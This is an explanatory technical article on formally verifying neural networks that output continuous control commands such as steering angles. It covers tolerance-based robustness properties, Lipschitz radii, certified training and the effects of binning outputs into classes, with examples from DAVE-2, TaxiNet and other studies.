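# Formal verification of neural networks that output continuous control commands

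## Networks that output a control command, and what it means to verify one

Formal verification of a neural network means proving mathematically that its output meets a stated condition for every input in a stated set. Researchers built many of the tools for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. The usual condition for a classifier is that the category stays the same when the input changes slightly. Other networks output a number that controls a machine. For example, a network that steers a car might output 3.1 degrees for one camera image and 3.2 degrees for an almost identical one. A tool that only detects changes of category cannot determine whether that difference matters, so someone first has to express the requirement on the steering angle as a yes-or-no question.

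Production cars now use networks of this kind. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes how carmakers are replacing separate modules for perception, planning and control with end-to-end networks, which take in raw sensor data and directly output steering angles and acceleration commands. Tesla made the switch in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software. According to Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier supporting European approval, owners have driven over 6.5 billion miles with the system, which a driver must supervise throughout. The dossier's safety evidence consists of collision rates, driving records and scenario tests. Smaller systems work the same way. In *Curvature-Based End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Path Planning at Intersections*, Hajnorouzali, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to output steering curvature and ran it five times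 a second in the driver-assistance system openpilot. The network in *Beyond Planning* (2026) outputs throttle, brake and steering commands 20 times a second.

Several test problems in the field's annual competition come from aviation. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists a controller that uses camera images to keep a taxiing aircraft near the centre line, a network that estimates the remaining life of an aircraft component, and ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that issue turn advisories to prevent mid-air collisions.

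### DAVE-2: one image in, one number out

The usual small example is DAVE-2, which NVIDIA built in 2016 and later renamed PilotNet. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, recorded about 72 hours of human driving, kept the stretches where the driver stayed in a lane, and paired single camera images with the driver's steering command at that moment. They added artificially shifted and rotated views, with corrected commands, so the network would learn to recover from a bad position. They then trained the network to reduce the mean squared error between its output and the desired command. On the road, the network receives one image from a single front-facing camera and returns one steering command, 30 times a second.

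Each image passes through nine layers. The first normalises the pixel values. The next five are convolutional, and each slides small grids of weights across the image (5 by 5 in the first three layers, 3 by 3 in the last two) to detect the same local patterns everywhere. Three fully connected layers then lead to the output, and each unit in them takes a weighted sum of all the values from the layer before. The network has about 250,000 adjustable parameters.

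The output is 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. It is negative for left turns and positive for right turns. The NVIDIA team chose 1/r over r because the radius becomes infinite when the car drives straight, while 1/r passes smoothly through zero. 1/r is easy to convert into a wheel angle. On a car with a 3-metre wheelbase, a turning radius of 100 metres means the front wheels are turned by about 1.7 degrees.

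Weighted sums alone could only ever produce a linear function of the pixels. Networks therefore apply a simple nonlinear function after each sum, most often the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(z) = max(z, 0)

A ReLU unit changes a negative sum to zero and passes a positive sum through unchanged. A network of these units therefore computes a function made of linear pieces, which bends where a unit switches between zero and a positive value. Most of the mathematics of verification relies on this piecewise linear structure.

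Copies of DAVE-2 differ in ways that affect verification, which takes more work as the network grows. *Explorations and Lessons Learned in Building an Autonomous Formula SAE Car* (2019) lists ReLU after every hidden layer among its additions to the design. *End to End Vehicle Lateral Control Using a Single Fisheye Camera* (2018) presents a network "close to the one from Nvidia" that has five fully connected layers. The largest holds 1,152 × 1,164 weights, or 1.34 million, over five times the number NVIDIA reported for all of DAVE-2. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, use a version with four fully connected layers (presumably counting the output), a colour image of 200 by 66 pixels and about 107,000 ReLU units. They trained smaller networks to imitate it and verified those instead, because their method takes more computation on larger networks.

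*The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a later version of PilotNet that produced a desired trajectory for a separate controller to follow. This version drove about 500 km of highway on average before a human had to take over. The 2016 design is simpler to verify because it has a single output.

An output that is a real number, such as 1/r or a steering angle, is a regression output. A classifier instead computes one score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. A network that guides a vehicle can have either kind of output. ACAS Xu, for example, advises aircraft on turns by computing five scores and choosing the advisory with the lowest score.

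### Stating a question about a region of inputs

Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, give the general form of a verification question. For a network f, a set of inputs X and a condition P on the output:

for all x in X, the output f(x) satisfies P.

The set X is the input region. Most often it contains everything within a distance ε of one particular image x₀, which in symbols is {x : ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε}. Its shape depends on how one measures distance between two images, and three measures are common:

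- the L1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all the pixel values;
- the L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes;
- the L∞ norm (L-infinity) is the largest change to any single value.

The choice of norm greatly affects which images a region contains. A colour image of 200 by 66 pixels has 39,600 values, each between 0 and 1 here. Changing every value by 0.01, which nobody would notice, gives an L∞ distance of 0.01, an L2 distance of about 2 and an L1 distance of 396. Changing one value from 0 to 1 gives a distance of 1 in all three norms. An L∞ region of radius 0.01 therefore includes the faint overall change and excludes the single-value change, while an L2 region of radius 1 does the opposite.

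A region can also be a straight line between two images. Ghalan and colleagues blend a clear frame with, for example, a foggy frame from the same position, and a number from 0 to 1 sets the strength of the fog. They use this instead of a ball around an image because, they argue, a ball large enough to contain a night-time version of a road scene also contains images that no camera could form.

### Why checking points does not prove anything about a region

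A network with two ReLU units is enough to show the difficulty. Let the input x run from 0 to 1, as the strength of the fog might, and let the output be the resulting change in steering, in degrees:

h₁ = ReLU(x − 0.9)

h₂ = ReLU(x − 0.95)

output = 100·h₁ − 200·h₂

Suppose P requires the change to stay within 2 degrees, and an engineer tests x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. For every tested value up to 0.9, both units give zero, so the output is zero. At x = 1, the units give 0.1 and 0.05, and the output is 10 − 10 = 0. All eleven tests pass. At x = 0.95, however, the units give 0.05 and 0, and the steering changes by 5 degrees. The network violates P everywhere between 0.92 and 0.98.

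A grid of 101 points would detect this spike. But moving the two thresholds to 0.99 and 0.995 and raising the weights to 1,000 and 2,000 would put the same 5-degree spike between the last two points of that grid. For any fixed grid, there are thresholds and weights that produce a spike the grid misses.

The weights show that the output can bend only at 0.9 and 0.95, where a unit switches on, and is a straight line in between. Each straight segment has its highest and lowest values at its ends, so it is enough to evaluate the network at 0, 0.9, 0.95 and 1. The results are 0, 0, 5 and 0, so the output ranges over exactly 0 to 5 degrees. This disproves "within 2 degrees" and proves "within 6 degrees" for every input.

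Something similar happens in trained steering networks. Ghalan and colleagues tested a network trained only on clear conditions, using frames of a simulated city road with a low sun. The average steering bias was 0.37 times their allowed limit with the disturbance at full strength, but 1.87 times the limit at 60% strength. Checking only the full-strength frames would have passed a network that left its lane on every lap in their simulator.

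### Testing, falsification and verification

Testing shows how the network behaves on chosen inputs. A falsifier searches the region for a counterexample, which is an input that violates the property. A single counterexample disproves the property, but if the search finds none, the property may still be false. A verifier can prove that the property holds for the whole region.

SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, shows how a failed attempt at falsification can be reported as verification. It spreads sample points evenly through the input region, picks those with the most extreme outputs and uses optimisation to make the outputs more extreme. If none of the outputs it finds violates the property, it can report that the property holds. Its developer describes these reports as "high-confidence but unsound". Many verifiers also begin with a quick search for counterexamples, and attempt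 a proof only when the search finds none.

A verifier is sound if it never reports that a property is proved when it is violated. It is complete if, given enough time, it always decides whether the property holds. A sound but incomplete verifier may return "unknown". In the two-unit example, a coarse method might prove only that the output lies between −10 and 10 degrees, which doesn't settle whether it stays within 6 degrees.

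A safety argument needs soundness. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a method complete if it confirms every true property. It notes that an ordinary search for counterexamples is complete in this sense if it answers "true" whenever it finds none, since a true property has no counterexamples. But the search also answers "true" when it misses a counterexample, so it is not sound. The competition's scoring reflects the difference in stakes. It awards 10 points for a correct answer and none for "unknown", and deducts 150 for a wrong answer.

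Complete verification can be slow. Each ReLU unit is either at zero or active, so n units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, and a complete verifier may in principle have to consider them all. Exact verification is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and *E-Globe* (2026) gives this as the reason complete verifiers scale poorly to large networks. Ladner and colleagues report a trial in which α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions about image classifiers and left 2,994 undecided.

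A soundness guarantee also may not hold for the deployed network. Verifiers analyse a network that computes with exact real numbers, but the computer in a car rounds, and the result can depend on the precision and the order of the operations. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. Szász and colleagues built networks that use such differences to switch behaviour once deployed, and every verifier they tried failed to detect this. These were deliberate attacks. In a network that nobody has tampered with, rounding is more of a concern when the output is very close to the limit.

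### Why "the same output" is the wrong property for steering

*2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, Grese and Pasareanu's practical guidance on safety-critical networks, states the standard robustness property as a guarantee that the network "will produce the same output" for every input within a given distance. This is a sensible requirement for a classifier. If the top class scores 0.9 and the next scores 0.4, small changes to the image shift both scores but leave the same class on top.

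A regression output has no such buffer. In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) shifted parts of 200 road images sideways and recorded PilotNet's output. When they moved the parts that mattered most for steering, such as lane markings and parked cars, the steering command changed in proportion to the shift. Moving only the background also changed the command, but much less. A steering network should respond to the first kind of shift, since a lane that appears further to the left calls for a different angle.

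A ReLU network is piecewise linear, which leads to the same conclusion. On each piece, the output is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, so it stays exactly the same throughout a region only if all those weights are zero. Such a network would steer identically whatever the camera recorded in that region. Exact equality therefore fails for practically every useful steering network at practically every image, and a report of that failure gives the engineer no information about safety.

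The property has to allow the output to change, up to a chosen tolerance. Current competition tools can take such a condition directly because the standard format lets the user set numerical limits on an output. For example, the specification for the taxiing aircraft requires the controller's output to stay inside a band around a linear formula. DLV, a 2017 tool that searches a classifier layer by layer for a change of class, does not accept numerical limits, so a user who wants to apply it to a steering network must first decide which angles count as the same answer.

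## When a changed steering angle still counts as safe

To turn a steering requirement into a yes-or-no question, an engineer has to choose two numbers besides the input region: an angle to compare the output with, and the largest acceptable distance from it. The angle is the reference output, r, and the distance is the tolerance, τ. A network f satisfies the tolerance property on a region X if

|f(x′) − r| ≤ τ for every x′ in X.

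The condition |f(x′) − r| ≤ τ is equivalent to two linear limits, f(x′) ≥ r − τ and f(x′) ≤ r + τ, which current verifiers accept. With r = 3 degrees and τ = 2 degrees, the output may lie anywhere from 1 to 5 degrees.

### The driver's angle or the network's own

The reference can be the human label, meaning the angle a driver chose for the unperturbed image x₀, or it can be the network's own output for that image, f(x₀). The choice can reverse the verdict. Suppose the driver steered 5 degrees, the tolerance is 2 degrees, and a verifier has found the exact range of outputs over the region for two networks:

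| | Output for x₀ | Range over the region | Largest distance from the label | Largest distance from own output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 9.0° | 8.5° to 9.5° | 4.5° (violated) | 0.5° (holds) |
| Network B | 6.5° | 3.5° to 6.8° | 1.8° (holds) | 3.0° (violated) |

Network A steers almost twice as sharply as the driver for every image in the region, yet it still passes if its own output is the reference. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in stability guarantees, makes the same point about classifiers. A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, even if the prediction is confidently wrong. Network B's output varies by 3.3 degrees within the region, but the label version of the property accepts this because the range extends to both sides of the driver's angle.

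A proof of stability also gives a guarantee about accuracy if the image has a label. Let e be the network's error on the unperturbed image, |f(x₀) − label|. If the output stays within τ of f(x₀), it stays within τ + e of the label. For Network A this bound is 0.5 + 4 = 4.5 degrees, which happens to be exact.

A safety test that compares the output with the labelled steering angle can't be applied to a new image on the road, because only recorded driving has labels. For this reason, Zhang and Frank (2026) centre their certificates in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* on the model's own prediction and measure accuracy separately. Their main test model estimates the rotation angle of a handwritten digit. For 95 of 100 test images, the prediction was within 10 degrees of the true angle and was certified to move by at most 10 degrees under any perturbation with an L2 norm of up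 to 0.15.

Zhang and Frank also found that the earlier methods they compare with certify steering outputs against a reference value the vehicle would never act on. These methods deploy a smoothed model, which combines the original network's outputs over many noisy copies of the image, but they certify that its output stays near the original network's output.

When Ghalan and colleagues add fog or darkness to a frame, they compare the network's output with its output on the clear frame. Their certificates for clear weather are therefore vacuous, as they acknowledge, because the output is compared with itself and the deviation is always zero. Their evidence that the networks steer well in clear weather comes from simulated laps.

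Whichever reference angle an engineer picks, the property assumes that the correct steering angle is the same throughout the region. That is reasonable for faint noise or light fog, but wrong for a region that includes large sideways shifts of the lane, which should change the steering. *DeepTest* (2017) describes a tool for testing steering networks on altered images. In its tests, the angle should stay nearly the same under different lighting, weather or blur, but under shifts and rotations only if they are small.

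### Where the tolerance comes from

The simplest tolerance is a fixed number. Cheng (2019), in *Towards Robust Direct Perception Networks for Automated Driving*, suggests basing it on a quality contract between a carmaker and its supplier or on the scatter in human labelling. In his informal trials, two attempts to mark the lane centre on the same 1,280-pixel-wide image commonly differed by 10 pixels. If the label is the reference, a network held to a tolerance smaller than that scatter could fail for disagreeing with a label that the annotator might not reproduce.

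A fixed limit on the change in steering angle makes sense only if a change of that size is known to be harmless in every situation the region covers. Even small angles can matter, since turning the front wheels less than 2 degrees is enough to follow a curve with a 100-metre radius. The specification also has to state whether the limit applies at the road wheels or at the steering wheel, which turns much further.

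A second approach ties the tolerance to the network's average error. DeepTest's developers reasoned that no single angle is correct for an image, so a tight limit raises false alarms and a loose one misses real faults. Their rule accepts an output for an altered image if

(label − output)² ≤ λ · MSE,

where MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images and λ is a number the tester chooses. This is the tolerance property with the label as reference and τ = √(λ · MSE). SDLV, an extension of DLV to steering angles, also uses an error-based tolerance.

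The rule assumes that the network's usual error is safe, and it allows larger deviations for a less accurate network. *DeepTest* lists mean squared errors of 0.06 for Chauffeur and 0.10 for Epoch, two entries in a steering competition run by the education company Udacity. Their outputs range from −1 to 1, representing front-wheel angles of up to 25 degrees in either direction. If the errors are on that scale, λ = 3 allows Chauffeur to deviate by 10.6 degrees and Epoch by 13.7. The rule is also lenient because fewer than 1/λ of the original images can have a squared error above λ times the mean. With λ = 3, fewer than a third of them can fail, however badly the network steers.

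The tolerance rule can still expose instability. In *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations*, Zhong, Tian and Ray (2020) applied it to DAVE-2, Epoch and Chauffeur, using simulator images with artificial rain and fog. For 45.8% of the images that Epoch handled correctly, more than a quarter of the variants fell outside the tolerance. The study tested sampled variants and did not prove a result for all possible ones.

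An engineer can also derive the limit from the vehicle's motion, which is the only one of these approaches that connects the limit to whether the car leaves its lane. Ghalan and colleagues use the spare room in the lane to calculate a limit of about 0.84 degrees of sustained steering error at 20 miles an hour. The calculation requires a speed, a model of how the car responds and an estimate of how long an error lasts. The resulting limit is less than a tenth of what the error-based rule would allow Chauffeur.

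### One-sided limits and several outputs

The band need not be symmetric. If a car is close to the right-hand kerb, its engineers might allow a deviation of 1.5 degrees to the left and only 0.5 to the right, which gives r − 0.5 ≤ f(x′) ≤ r + 1.5 when left is positive. They can also drop one limit.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, used one-sided limits on an Audi network that turns a camera image into the car's next waypoint and orientation. They wanted to prove that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. The set of all images of right-bending roads can't be written as limits on pixel values, so they trained a small classifier to recognise such roads from the values in the network's late layers. They then asked whether any combination of late-layer values could make the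 classifier output "bends right" while the network steers far left.

Cheng and colleagues proved that property only for late-layer values within limits taken from the training data, so a monitor in the car must raise a warning whenever a value falls outside them. The proof also assumes that the small classifier recognises every right-hand bend. They could not prove the stricter property that the network never suggests driving straight on when the road bends right, and they suspected that the network itself was at fault.

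The property extends naturally to a network with several outputs by giving each output j its own reference r_j and tolerance τ_j, and requiring |f_j(x′) − r_j| ≤ τ_j for every j. The tolerances have to be separate because the outputs can measure different quantities, such as position for a waypoint and angle for an orientation. A verifier can check the outputs one at a time, and the property holds only if every check succeeds.

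Separate limits on steering and throttle don't work when only a combination of the two is dangerous. A steering angle of 6 degrees may be safe at walking pace but unsafe at high throttle, so separate limits would either forbid the slow turn or allow the fast one. Cheng and colleagues define the dangerous outcome as a set of linear inequalities that all hold at once, such as "steering above 5 degrees and throttle above 0.6". The verifier must then show that no input in the region produces an output that satisfies all of them.

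### Output margin and input radius

A yes-or-no verdict gives no indication of how close the network came to the limit. The output margin does:

margin = τ − (largest value of |f(x′) − r| over the region).

The property holds if the margin is zero or more. In the table above, Network A's margin is 1.5 degrees when the reference is its own output and −2.5 degrees when the reference is the label.

The margin is defined for a region of fixed size, whereas the input radius is the largest ε for which the output provably stays within τ of the reference for every input within distance ε of x₀. As ε grows, the region includes more inputs, so the largest deviation can only rise and the margin can only fall. For an exact verifier, the input radius is the ε at which the margin reaches zero.

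This can happen abruptly, as in the two-unit network from the previous section. Its output, the change in steering as fog strengthens, is zero up to a strength of 0.9, rises to 5 degrees at 0.95 and returns to zero at 1. With x₀ = 0.5, the network's own output at x₀ as the reference and τ = 2 degrees, the margin is the full 2 degrees for every ε up to 0.4. It falls to zero at ε = 0.42 and is −3 degrees from ε = 0.45 onward. The input radius is 0.42, but a verifier that checked only ε = 0.4 would report the largest possible margin.

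A complete verifier can find the radius by bisection, as Brau and colleagues note. The engineer starts with an ε that is certainly too large and checks whether the property holds at half that value. If it does, the radius lies in the upper half of the interval, and otherwise in the lower half. Each check halves the interval, so ten checks narrow it to about a thousandth of its original length. With an incomplete verifier, the same procedure gives a smaller radius because every "unknown" has to count as a failure.

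### A radius from the steepest slope

One number can replace this search if it limits how fast the output changes. Suppose that for all inputs x and x′

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ K · ‖x − x′‖.

This is the Lipschitz condition, and K is a Lipschitz constant of the network. A perturbation of size ε moves the output by at most Kε, so the input radius within which the output stays within τ of f(x₀) is at least τ/K. If the output is compared with the label instead of f(x₀), the initial error e reduces the remaining tolerance to τ − e, and the guaranteed radius is (τ − e)/K.

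If the tolerance is 2 degrees and the network's output changes by at most 8 degrees per unit of L2 distance, the guaranteed radius is 2/8 = 0.25. If the tolerance is measured from the label and the network's original output is already 1.2 degrees away from it, the radius falls to 0.8/8 = 0.1. Both radii are small. In a colour image of 200 by 66 pixels, spreading an L2 distance of 0.25 evenly over all 39,600 values changes each by 0.0013, about a third of one brightness step in an 8-bit image.

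The estimate τ/K is usually smaller than the true radius because K has to cover the steepest slope anywhere in the input space, even when the output around x₀ is flat. In the two-unit network, the steepest slope is 100 degrees per unit of fog strength, so τ/K = 0.02, while the true radius at x₀ = 0.5 is 0.42.

Finding the smallest valid K is difficult in a large network. It is faster to compute a constant for each layer and multiply them. For L2 distance, a layer's constant is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a vector, and ReLU never increases a distance. In the two-unit network, the first layer has a constant of √2 ≈ 1.41 and the output layer √(100² + 200²) ≈ 224, so the product is about 316. The guaranteed radius shrinks to 0.006, one sixty-sixth of the true value. The product is too large unless the change that one layer stretches most is also the change the next layer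 stretches most, which rarely happens. These overestimates multiply across layers, so if each of eight layers contributes a factor of 2, the final constant is 256 times too large.

Underestimating K is dangerous because it makes the radius too large. Brau and colleagues warn that the power method, a common way of computing a layer's constant, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early gives an underestimate.

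Some researchers favour networks whose layers are designed to keep K at a chosen value, usually 1. In a comparison of two image classifiers on the same picture, an ordinary network's top score led the second by 10.2, but a change to the image of size 0.07 or so was enough to erase that lead. A network with K = 1 was guaranteed to keep its classification for any change smaller than about 0.24. The same design would suit a steering network, because each certificate would take only one pass through the network. For a single output, networks of this type can in theory approximate any function that obeys the limit on K. However, that limit also prevents the network from steering correctly for two similar images that call for very different angles.

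### Building the tolerance into training

The methods described so far measure a network after training, whereas Cheng trained networks to respect the tolerance. He worked on direct perception, in which a network turns an image into a quantity a controller can use, such as the position of the lane or the distance to the car ahead.

Cheng's loss does not penalise deviations from the label up to a tolerance Δ, which plays the role of τ. For larger deviations, the error is the amount by which the deviation exceeds Δ. The loss squares these errors, adds them up over the outputs and averages over the training images. With Δ = 0 it is the usual mean squared error, which penalises every deviation.

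The robust version adds a layer index l and a perturbation size κ. For each training image, it takes the values that enter layer l, lets each vary by up to κ in either direction, and calculates an interval [L, U] that is guaranteed to contain every resulting output. The error for that image is the average of the errors at L and U. In one of Cheng's examples, the band runs from −1 to 4 and the output interval from −2 to 5.5. L is 1 below the band and U is 1.5 above it, so the error is 1.25.

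If this loss reaches zero on the whole training set, then any new image whose values at layer l are all within κ of those of some training image is guaranteed to produce an output within Δ of that training image's label. Because the guarantee is measured from the human label, it covers accuracy as well as stability.

The guarantee applies to a region of internal values, though, not to a region of images. Starting at a late layer keeps the interval narrow and requires little computation, but the method doesn't limit how far a small change to the pixels can move the values at layer l. An engineer could extend the guarantee to images by using a Lipschitz constant for the earlier layers. If a unit of input change moves each of these values by at most K₁, the guarantee covers an input radius of at least κ/K₁. Such constants are pessimistic, so the true radius may be larger. Cheng also concedes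 that in practice the loss never approaches zero. The guarantee still applies to any single training image whose own error is zero, but not to the training set as a whole.

For the experiment, Cheng used TuSimple, a public collection of motorway images with marked lanes. The network took a 320 by 128 pixel greyscale image and predicted the horizontal position of the car's lane centre at a fixed height in the original image. He trained 20 networks from different random starting points for 30 passes through the data, kept the best six, and trained those for another 10 passes with the robust loss, using Δ = 10 pixels and κ = 0.01.

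Cheng then attacked each network before and after robust training. The attack changes all the pixels in one step, in the direction that most affects the output, and he recorded the smallest step that moved an originally perfect prediction by 80 pixels. After robust training, the step had to be larger for a large share of the images in some networks, but there was little difference in others. Average accuracy stayed about the same.

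This is weak evidence for provable robustness. A one-step attack is easy to resist, and 80 pixels is eight times the tolerance. Cheng doesn't mention giving the original networks matching extra training, so longer training alone might explain part of the gain. He describes the evaluation as initial and asks for tests on more data sets and more values of Δ, κ and l.

Certified training has since developed mainly around classifiers. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines robustness as the correct class keeping the highest score, which doesn't directly apply to a single steering angle. Work on regression is more scattered. *Direct Interval Propagation Methods using Neural-Network Surrogates for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applies interval calculations like Cheng's to regression networks that stand in for physical simulations. *Learning Certified Neural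 Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) uses intervals to train controllers. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) certifies error bounds for a network that estimates position and orientation from images of runway markings or a road sign. In 500,000 sampled poses for each target, no error exceeded its bound.

Zhang and Frank leave the trained network as it is and average its outputs over images with random noise. The averaged output changes more gradually, and the simplest form of their certificate shows how much stability this buys:

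radius = σ · √ln(1 + τ²/C),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel value and C is the variance of the original network's output under that noise. If σ = 0.5, τ = 10 degrees and the noisy outputs have a standard deviation of 20 degrees, then τ²/C = 0.25 and the radius is about 0.24. A network that reacts less to the noise has a smaller C and gets a larger radius.

Zhang and Frank's best version also uses the slope of the averaged output and the known limits on the angle. On the rotated digits it reached a mean radius of 0.210, compared with 0.120 for the best earlier method. To test how tight the certificates were, they attacked 100 images at a lower noise level, where the mean certified radius was about 0.15. For the 82 images where the attack succeeded within its search limit, the smallest successful perturbation was on average 3.4 times the certified radius. For two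 images it was smaller than the certified radius, so those certificates were false. Zhang and Frank attribute this to sampling error, because they estimate C and the slope from a finite number of noisy images. Their certificates therefore hold only with high probability, so the method is not sound in the sense required of a verifier.

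## Dividing the steering range into fixed classes, and what is lost

The simplest way to give a steering network classes is to divide its output range into intervals, or bins, before looking at any image, and treat each bin as a class. With bins 10 degrees wide, one class might cover −5 to 5 degrees and the next 5 to 15. The network fails the test at an image if some input in the region produces an angle in a different bin. A tool built for classifiers can check this, but the engineer now chooses a bin width w instead of the tolerance τ.

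### Thresholding a trained network or training a new one

An engineer can bin the output of a trained regression network without changing the network. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, did this with TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates a taxiing aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. Because the controller in their model worked with discrete positions, they divided the distance (−8 to 8 metres) into five bins of 3.2 metres and the heading (−35 to 35 degrees) into three bins of about 23.3 degrees. They counted how often the estimate fell in the wrong bin and used these frequencies to calculate the probability that the aircraft would leave the taxiway.

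Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, use the same bins and concede that such a division can introduce inaccuracies. For example, an aircraft pointing 11 degrees off course is in the same class as one pointing straight ahead.

The alternative is to train a new network with one output per bin. *Regression as Classification* (Stewart, Bach and colleagues, 2022) describes the general method, which is to replace each numerical label with the bin whose midpoint is nearest, then train a classifier on the bins. To get a real number back, one can convert the classifier's scores to probabilities and use them to weight an average of the midpoints.

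A proof about the new classifier does not apply to a regression network, even one trained on the same images. The two can also fail differently. A ReLU regression network has continuous output, so its angle must pass through every bin between the first and the last as an image gradually changes. In a network with one output per bin, the top score can switch directly from the far-left bin to the far-right bin.

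### Three classes: left, straight and right

Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues (2019), in *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?*, trained classifiers of this second kind on 33,608 images from Udacity's steering competition. They labelled an image "right" if its steering angle was above 3.75 degrees, "left" if it was below −3.75 degrees and "straight" in between. These thresholds are ±0.15 in the competition's log, which stores each angle divided by 25. About 70% of the images were "straight". A three-output version of Epoch chose the correct class for 90% of images, and a three-output version of DAVE-2 for 86%.

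They then searched for the smallest L2 change to an image that would make each classifier return a chosen wrong class. They used 300 images and tried both wrong classes for each. On the Epoch version, every attack succeeded with a change of 0.82. Spread evenly over the 49,152 values of a 128 by 128 colour image, a change of that size alters each value by 0.0037, which is less than one brightness step in an 8-bit image.

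The DAVE-2 version needed a change of size 121.01, which Chernikova and colleagues attribute to its greater complexity. This figure is questionable because they describe the altered images as very similar to the originals. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they state, a change of that size spread evenly would alter every value by more than half the full range.

They also attacked a regression version of Epoch on 100 images, pushing its output away from the human label. The squared error grew by a factor of 2.4 for the median image, more than 20 for the worst tenth, and 69 at most. These ratios don't show whether the output left a tolerance band, since a very small error can still be small after growing 69-fold. The classifier results don't show this either, because the classifier picks one of three classes and doesn't output an angle.

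In the one regression example illustrated, the angle moved from −4.25 to −2.25 degrees. With a cut at −3.75, this counts as a change from left to straight. The same 2-degree change starting from −3.5 would stay within "straight", as would a change from −3.7 to 3.7 degrees. A change from −4 to −50 would stay within "left", which extends to the end of the recorded range at about −51.

### Ninety-five classes

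Eraqi, Moustafa and Honer (2017) used much narrower bins in *End-to-End Deep Learning for Steering Autonomous Vehicles Considering Temporal Dependencies*. Their network has 95 outputs, spaced 4 degrees apart, for steering-wheel angles from −190 to 190 degrees. At the steering ratios they cite, 12:1 to 20:1, one bin corresponds to 0.2 to 0.33 degrees at the road wheels.

Their objection to ordinary classes concerns training. The usual classification loss ignores the distance between classes, so choosing the neighbouring bin can cost the network as much as choosing one 100 degrees away. Narrow bins also require more data, because every class needs its own examples. Eraqi and colleagues therefore trained the 95 outputs to form a sine wave whose position encodes the angle:

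Yᵢ = sin(2π(i − 1)/(N − 1) − πφ/(2φₘₐₓ)),

where Yᵢ is the target for output i, N is 95, φ is the steering angle and φₘₐₓ is 190 degrees. A slightly different angle shifts the wave slightly, which changes the targets only a little. To steer, the system fits a sine wave to the outputs and calculates the angle from its position, so the final result is again a continuous number.

They tested on one hour of driving from recordings they had kept out of training. The table gives the root mean square error in degrees at the steering wheel, for networks that use one image and for networks that also use the preceding 5 seconds:

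| Output | One image | With preceding 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Single number | 17.77 | 16.01 |
| Ordinary classes | 18.70 | 17.84 |
| Sine wave | 17.44 | 14.93 |

The sine wave gave the lowest error in both columns, but it is poorly suited to a class-based verification tool. Steering from one end of the range to the other shifts the wave by only half its length, so the highest output changes only about every 8 degrees. This follows from the formula, though Eraqi and colleagues do not discuss it. A tool that checks whether the highest output changes would therefore use bins twice as wide as the spacing suggests.

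The effect of classes on driving seems to depend on details such as the training loss. Kishky, Eraqi and Elsayed (2024), in *End-to-end Steering for Autonomous Vehicles via Conditional Imitation Co-learning*, divided the steering range into nine classes and tested driving in the simulator CARLA. In the training town and weather, their ordinary classifier reached its destination in 72% of drives and the regression network in 95%. In an unseen town with unseen weather, the rates were 33% and 46%. Adding the squared error of the decoded angle to the classifier's loss, with the best of three weightings, raised its rates to 97% and 56%.

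Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, divided the steering range in Udacity's simulator into 200 bins of 0.25 degrees. Their classifier averaged zero to one crashes per lap, while the regression version averaged two. The classifier chose the correct bin for only 67% of test images, but the wrong bins were often just a few places away. They note that such an angle may still be safe, so a change of class was not a reliable sign of danger in this experiment.

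### How often a bin gives the wrong verdict

None of these studies calculates how often a bin test and a tolerance test give different results. The rates here follow from the definitions by simple arithmetic.

Two angles in the same bin can differ by any amount less than the bin width w. With 10-degree bins from −5 to 5 and from 5 to 15, a 0.2-degree change from 4.9 to 5.1 fails the test because it crosses a bin boundary, while a 9.8-degree change from −4.9 to 4.9 passes.

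If a perturbation moves the output by d degrees, less than the bin width w, and the starting angle is equally likely to be anywhere in its bin, the output crosses into the next bin with probability d/w. An upward move crosses only if it starts within d of the upper edge, a strip that takes up d/w of the bin, and the same reasoning applies to a downward move and the lower edge. *On Bochner's and Polya's Characterizations of Positive-Definite Kernels* (2016) contains the equivalent result for a technique that sorts data into randomly placed bins, where two points a distance r apart share a bin with probability 1 − r/w, or zero if r exceeds w.

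If errors rarely exceed the bin width w, the share of estimates in the wrong bin should be close to the average error divided by w. For TaxiNet, Păsăreanu and colleagues report average errors of 7.86 degrees in heading and 1.185 metres in distance. Dividing by w gives expected shares of 34% and 37%, and the observed shares were 30% and 37.6%. This is only a rough check, because the true values were not evenly spread over the bins and the errors are differences between true and estimated values, not between outputs for clean and perturbed images.

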